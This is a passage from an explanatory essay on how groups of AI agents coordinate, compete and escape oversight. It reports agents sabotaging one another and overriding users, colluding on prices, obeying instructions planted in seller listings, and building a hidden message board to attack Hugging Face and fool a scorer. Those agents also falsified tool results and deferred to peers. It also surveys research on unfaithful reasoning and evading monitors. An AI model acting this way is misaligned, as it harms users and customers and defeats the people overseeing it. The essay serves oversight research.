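Many agents in the larger computing teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 82% and 25%. Some agents also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a measure of total value would reward it, even though the researchers whose jobs were stopped might object.

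In group orders, between 65% and 77% of team runs included at least one override, such as an agent removing an item that another agent's user had asked for. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made a claim about a person without having evidence for it. Paliskara and colleagues used Claude models to identify these claims and to judge consent, and didn't check those judgments against human ones. They also couldn't show that overrides or unsupported claims caused the poor results.

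The evidence about timing is better. The agent that placed the order was sent the special request in at least 94% of completed runs, but had it in context when paying in only 47% to 67%. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had the message by then, and 19% to 36% of the time when it didn't. If Nadia's guests all had assistants, her sister's assistant could have announced that her sister was vegetarian, but too late to affect the order.

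The fixes that worked were different in each setting:

| Setting | Problem | What helped | Result with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | Nobody set priorities | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Merge queue | Agents merged changes with little regard to their value | Giving every agent the release manager's priorities, and a lead that dropped the last change | 97% of the best value for both |
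| Clinic | Agents offered a later date or a waiting list | Instructions to book the same day, use facts from other callers and finish booking before ending the call | 95.3% and 91.8%, above their coordinators |
| Group orders | Agents paid before reading messages | Software that blocked payment until the agent had read them | Rescued 73.1% and 62.3% of failed runs |

Rerunning the failed group orders without changes fixed 45.5% and 30.3% of them, so the software accounts for only part of the last result. Letting only a lead agent pay worked no better than a rerun, even though having a lead agent had helped with computing.

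All these fixes need someone who can set rules for everyone's agents. A clinic or a booking site can do that on its own system, but there may be no such authority over two strangers' assistants. Using a single coordinator isn't always possible, since everyone would have to trust it with their private information. *CalBench* (2026) tests whether agents with separate calendars can agree on meeting times without revealing too much about their users. For example, an agent may need to tell the others that its user is busy on Thursday, but it doesn't need to tell them that the user is seeing a doctor.

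### Three orders that could not all be carried out

In the clinic and the computing tests, agents mostly let people down through neglect. They were far more hostile when one agent's instructions contradicted another's. In August 2026, Anthropic assigned three copies of the same model to port one Python program, each to a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

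All the models quickly treated the others' obstruction as deliberate and began to sabotage each other. They locked one another out of accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised harmful code as another agent's.

Each instruction was reasonable by itself. An agent told to move the program to Rust had nothing in its context about a colleague who wanted TypeScript, so when someone replaced its work, it treated the change as an obstacle to finishing the job. A human programmer would probably have stopped to ask who else was working on the program, knowing that the employer needed a working program more than a particular language. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rigidity in other simulations, where agents with fixed roles kept to their original instructions when they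 should have asked for new ones.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, the agents agreed a truce, or they never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, agents apologised in notes left with the code, removed their harmful programs and asked for a person to decide.

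The 98% describes only how the runs ended. Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace with them. It is also unclear whether Anthropic trained Mythos 5 to cooperate, so other developers can't assume that their next model will cooperate too.

Agents can also call a truce without asking their users, which is better than sabotage but still settles the users' disagreement for them. In several Mythos 5 runs, agents working for three different people held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then gave up the jobs their users had assigned.

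### Agreeing at the customers' expense

Agents that are supposed to compete can also collude. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, which cost each of them 10 to buy, and told each to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public list.

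An invented example shows why they don't need to talk. Three shops buy an item for £10, sell it for £15 and share 300 customers equally, so each makes 100 × £5 = £500 a round. A shop that cuts its price to £14.99 wins every customer and makes 300 × £4.99 = £1,497. If the others then drop to £10 for good, nobody makes a profit again. Let d be the value to the shop today of £1 of profit in the next round. Keeping the high price pays if:

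£500 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ £1,497, so d ≥ 0.67

A shop that values the next round's profit at least two thirds as much as this round's should therefore keep its price unchanged. It only needs to see what the other shops charge.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this reasoning with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Two agents told to think about long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two that considered only immediate profit charged about the competitive price.

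This is collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because customers pay for an arrangement they had no part in. Each agent serves its own principal well, so checking the agents one at a time would not reveal a fault. Instructing them not to collude may not help much. Huang and colleagues found that sellers warned against collusion often kept prices high if nothing in the market enforced the warning, although Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini did respond to such instructions.

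### Does a better model win more for its user?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers the most realistic evidence because it involved real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled in a chat channel without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard that the buyer already owned, and people later exchanged the goods.

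Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which nobody carried out the deals. In two of the four versions, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

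People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard also set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic adjusted for this, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices.

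The participants were volunteers from one company dealing with colleagues, so strangers might bargain harder. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) warns that shoppers whose small models run on their own devices could steadily lose money to merchants with large ones. But a better model doesn't always get more for its side. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, GPT-5.2 made more balanced deals as a buyer, leaving more of the gain to the seller.

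A stronger model therefore often gets its user a better price, but this depends on whether the model bargains to win or to be fair. Much of the advantage would disappear if everyone had the same model, because the extra $2.68 a seller gets comes from the buyer.

### Choosing among many sellers

With more sellers to choose from, an agent also has to search and compare. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with live music, and the purchase had value only if it met every requirement:

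customer's gain = value of having the need met × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Paying £12 for a meal worth £24 gains £12 if it fits and loses £12 if it doesn't.

When the software gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered performance further. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

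They also tended to take the first offer. In a test with three identical businesses, the first to make a proposal won 60% to 100% of the time. A restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better. Nadia's subagent did the same when it wrote to one restaurant and accepted its terms.

Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, protected its user against dishonest sellers by resisting every trick tested, including fake awards and instructions hidden in a business's description. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent all their payments to businesses that planted such instructions. These models are more than a year old, so the kinds of mistake they made matter more now than the figures.

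Agents in a simulated Nepalese town had a different weakness, in that they passed on little of the extra money they received. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) had 100 agents earn wages, run businesses and buy food for up to 26 simulated weeks. When tourists arrived at twelve times the original rate, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, but total wages rose by only 3%, which could be chance. Twenty randomly chosen agents who received a cash gift still had 96.7% of it about two weeks later, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

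Owners rarely used the price-setting tool and changed about 0.3% of menu prices, whether business was good or bad. The menus they started with may partly explain this. Agents in Anthropic's pricing game, who had little to do except set prices for profit, quickly learned to keep prices high. How agents price things may therefore depend heavily on what their instructions emphasise. Replacing the town's model with another changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, but all the agents in a run shared one model, so the results can't show whether an agent with a stronger model would beat its neighbours.

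### Would real users and mixed models do better?

Critics can object that these experiments exaggerate the problems agents have with one another. The researchers chose situations in which people's wishes clash, so the results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The users were mostly invented and never stepped in, whereas a real patient, for example, would call the clinic again. Many of the tests also pitted copies of one model against each other, and copies tend to make the same choices.

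Keppo and colleagues tested the point about identical agents directly:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The objection is partly right, because differences in patience and data weakened collusion. Collusion held up when the models differed in size, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Anthropic saw collusion in groups of up to eight sellers, so having many sellers may not be enough to prevent it either.

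Using different models can make miscoordination worse. The two driving models failed because they had learned different rules, and copies of one model would have pulled over to the same side. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes another problem with mixed groups in AI Village, where 27 agents from several developers work together on shared goals. The agents turned a charity's polite rejection of their software into a claim that the charity was using it. This resembles the invented claims in the group orders, although the Village's agents don't represent people with competing wishes.

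The employees in Project Deal had no reason to cheat their colleagues, but outside the experiment, a company could tune its agent to exploit other agents' habit of accepting the first offer.

Some field evidence on prices comes from simpler software. Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that after German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% at stations that used them in markets with two stations. Keppo and colleagues say companies have used language models for pricing too recently to provide similar public data. Researchers would need to compare prices before and after sellers adopt language models, and record whether competitors use the same model.

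To study bargaining, a large online marketplace could randomly assign models to its users and compare what they pay for similar goods. To study shared work, a calendar or group-ordering service could randomly give some groups one shared agent and others a separate agent for each member. The service would record whose requests the agents met, which requests they overrode, and how often people stepped in. If groups with separate agents did as well as groups sharing one once people could correct the agents, the gap in Worse Together would mostly reflect the absence of real users. If people stepped in constantly and still got worse results, the problem would be with the agents.

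## Whether readable messages let people oversee agents

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game agreed on minimum prices in messages that a person could have read. The main safety argument for having agents coordinate in ordinary language is that people can see what they are doing and step in. This requires that somebody records the messages and reads them in time, that the messages reflect what drives the agents' decisions, and that agents keep writing in a way that people understand.

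### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access. Three investigators from the evaluation group METR and the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

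The board was a server that supplied the agents with software. Agents created folders on it and used the folder names as messages. In the first message, an agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Many agents faced similar tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

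Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. By its classification, 97 were interested in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60, while roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

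Much of this was readable. One agent asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO" before emailing a dataset's owner. Another refused because the email would have been an attempt to trick a person into giving access, and the first agent dropped the idea. An agent noted in its private reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

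### Who was reading

The board's regular readers were other agents. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that even considered alerting a person, and none did.

Some people at OpenAI had also seen signs of the behaviour. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert worked out that agents in an evaluation were using the server this way, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation could continue. Engineers rebuilt the server after an outage in early July, which erased the board. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

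OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) judges its monitoring inadequate. OpenAI had models that read the reasoning of many agents and flagged bad behaviour, but they did not run on these evaluations. It had also deliberately switched off some safety filters to measure the full abilities of the models being tested. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, says the monitoring itself was intentionally disabled, while OpenAI says it failed to extend its safeguards to all internal evaluations.

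OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and adjusting its monitoring methods to detect this kind of behaviour, so it is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch unfamiliar behaviour. Somebody also has to act on an alert. The June responders knew about the board but let the evaluation continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

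The volume of text was another obstacle. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 messages that were not pieces of files. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 525 hours to read them, before starting on transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. The investigators therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made errors that took time to catch, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from another family.

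### Taking orders from peers

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to subagents and to communicate through an official collaboration tool. It believes this training led to the improvised message boards, because agents had benefited from working together and then looked for ways to do so without the tool. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks that training models as subagents was also an important reason they defer to other agents.

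In one case that fits that explanation well, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

The cause remains uncertain. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar explanation from an OpenAI researcher but did not investigate it. OpenAI's review of one training run found that agents increasingly shared data they should not have. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but does not separate the effect of subagent training from other causes. Some agents refused to join the attack, including one that called it "clearly unethical" and left the board.

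### When the words leave out the reason

A readable message can still be false. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as "isolated diagnostics". Agents also learned to falsify the recorded results of their own tool calls. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified results, and all the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

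The agents' private reasoning was more revealing. Many models work through a problem in writing before they act, in a text called a "chain of thought". In this text the agents openly discussed how to deceive the scorer, and they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. But a search of this text can find only the motives the agents wrote down.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer is to plant an influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the hint changed a model's answer, an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained models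 in settings where the models could earn rewards by cheating. The models learned to cheat almost every time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

A model can follow a simple hint without working anything out. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to reason through several steps. The models then generally wrote the steps down, and they needed substantial help to hide them from a monitor. Their written reasoning was therefore more informative when they needed it to do the task.

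People are more likely to catch an attack that lasts days, because it needs plans, and the plans are likely to appear somewhere in the text. A slight preference for restaurants that pay commission needs no plan, so Nadia's assistant could choose such a restaurant and give a sincere-looking explanation about ratings. Influence can also travel between agents without leaving an obvious trace. In the Taiwanese recall experiment by Hsu and colleagues, the comments shifted later agents' opinions through reasons that rarely repeated the comments.

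### Drifting away from ordinary language

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups argue that readable reasoning offers a real but fragile opportunity to oversee models. On hard problems, today's models must use their written reasoning as working memory, because they can do only a limited number of sequential steps before producing the next token. Models may also tend to write their thoughts down when they don't need to, because they learned from human text.

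Korbak and colleagues warn that training could weaken both effects. If developers reward only correct answers, nothing keeps the reasoning readable. If they reward reasoning for looking good, models may learn to write acceptable reasoning that no longer matches what they do. New designs could also let models reason in hidden states, as some systems for passing messages between agents already do. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning and consider the result when training and releasing the model.

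When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly on whether its answers were correct, the model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Arun Jose compared 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) and found that many trained to reason produced unreadable passages, although their final answers were clear. Claude models were an exception. Accuracy fell by 53% when models could use only the readable parts, so at least some of the unreadable text helped them reach correct answers.

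Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not noticeably make reasoning harder to monitor. They also found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Limiting tokens to save money may therefore make agents harder to oversee, even if the remaining reasoning is in ordinary English.

Developers who use monitors to correct an agent's reasoning during training may lose the warnings those monitors provide. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a coding agent that sometimes cheated. When they penalised it for reasoning about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

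There is less evidence about messages between agents. Anderson expects training with limits on tokens and turns to make these messages terser and harder to interpret. In the Hugging Face incident, agents ran words together and invented jargon, but this can't confirm Anderson's prediction because they had to fit each message into a folder name. For example, agents called themselves "poisoned" if their transcripts already showed an answer they had obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues found both the messages and the agents' reasoning difficult to interpret without a lot of context. Most of the board's raw entries were encoded pieces of about 5,900 files, 77% of which the investigators could decode.

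People can usually decipher terse shorthand like that of the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agents. A person with a glossary could probably have followed much of the board too, but somebody would have had to write the glossary while the agents were still inventing words.

### When a group lacks what each member has

A group of agents may be hard to stop even if every message is honest and easy to read and every agent would let a person stop it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible.

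They start with one agent, which can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Say an action is equally likely to gain £10 or lose £10. Acting at once gains nothing on average. If the person knows which outcome to expect and allows only the good one, waiting gains £5 on average, so an uncertain agent has a reason to wait. A person who makes mistakes is less worth waiting for. If the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, it prefers to wait when:

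|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ (2β)

Here μ is the value the agent expects, σ is its uncertainty and β measures how error-prone the person is. With σ = 4 and β = 2, the limit is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. An agent that expects a value of 3 waits, while one that expects 5 acts at once. If the uncertainty halves to 2, the limit drops to 1 and both act, so a more confident agent is less willing to wait.

An earlier version of the paper adds a second agent. Two countries have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks, and each system chooses without information about the other's choice. Each cell lists the payoff to system A, then the payoff to system B.

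| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. The same is true for B when A is off, so each system is corrigible by itself. They also do best together if both wait. But if A expects B to act, A gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. Both systems may therefore act without approval, and neither can do better by changing its choice alone. If each system can only act or wait, A expects to do better by acting when it thinks the chance that B will act is more than two-thirds.

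An overseer who tested either system alone would find that it waits. Its reasoning might even truthfully record that it would prefer to wait if the other did. The problem is what each expects the other to do, so the overseer has to examine them together.

Agrawal and colleagues mainly analyse cases where everyone gets the same payoff, though the agents may disagree about how large it will be. They prove that two individually corrigible agents remain corrigible together if the value of both acting is the sum of the values of each acting alone. This might be roughly true if one assistant books a table and another orders flowers, but not if both book tables for the same dinner, because the second table adds nothing. When values don't add up in this way, the group can fail to be corrigible. These results are about idealised agents and don't show how often language models would behave like this.

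Monitoring can fail for groups in a similar way. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking parts for subagents. Anderson uses the case to show that checking each agent separately can miss what the whole system is doing. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that simple agents could inadvertently form a larger one with goals that none of them has. The message board had some features of this, since agents ruined their own chances of completing a task in order to gather information for the others. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that guaranteeing each model's good behaviour is not enough if groups need a separate guarantee.

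### Imperfect text or unreadable numbers

Despite these failures, supporters of ordinary language can argue that text still shows far more than vectors do. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed who started the board, who gave the orders and why agents joined the attack. They traced assignments from a single coordinating agent to 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents. If the agents had exchanged hidden states, the investigators would first have needed a reliable way to translate them. Baker and colleagues offer more direct support. They found that a monitor that read their coding agent's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating, while one that saw only its actions and outputs caught 60%.

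Readability is a good reason to prefer text when people need to oversee agents, but it doesn't justify giving agents more freedom. OpenAI's staff investigated after security alerts about unusual network activity, an outage and odd use of credentials, all of which they could detect without reading any messages. Limits on access and checks on actions would be useful whether agents communicated in words or numbers.

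A stronger test would give groups of agents realistic work and secretly plant a motive in some of the agents, such as a reward for choosing a certain supplier. Some groups would write ordinary messages, some would work under tight token limits, and some would exchange hidden states that a separate model translated. One monitor would see only the agents' actions, a second would also see their messages, and a third would see their actions, messages and private reasoning. Researchers would compare how many planted motives each monitor caught before any harm occurred, at the same rate of false alarms.

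Some of the harmful jobs would have to be split into parts that look innocent on their own, with one monitor reading each agent's text separately and another reading the whole group's together. The researchers would also repeat the test as training continued. If reading the text greatly improved detection and continued to do so, the safety argument for having agents communicate in words would be much stronger. If it helped only with long, elaborate plans, people could rely on messages to uncover something like the Hugging Face attack, but would need other checks to find out whether an assistant was quietly favouring a restaurant.
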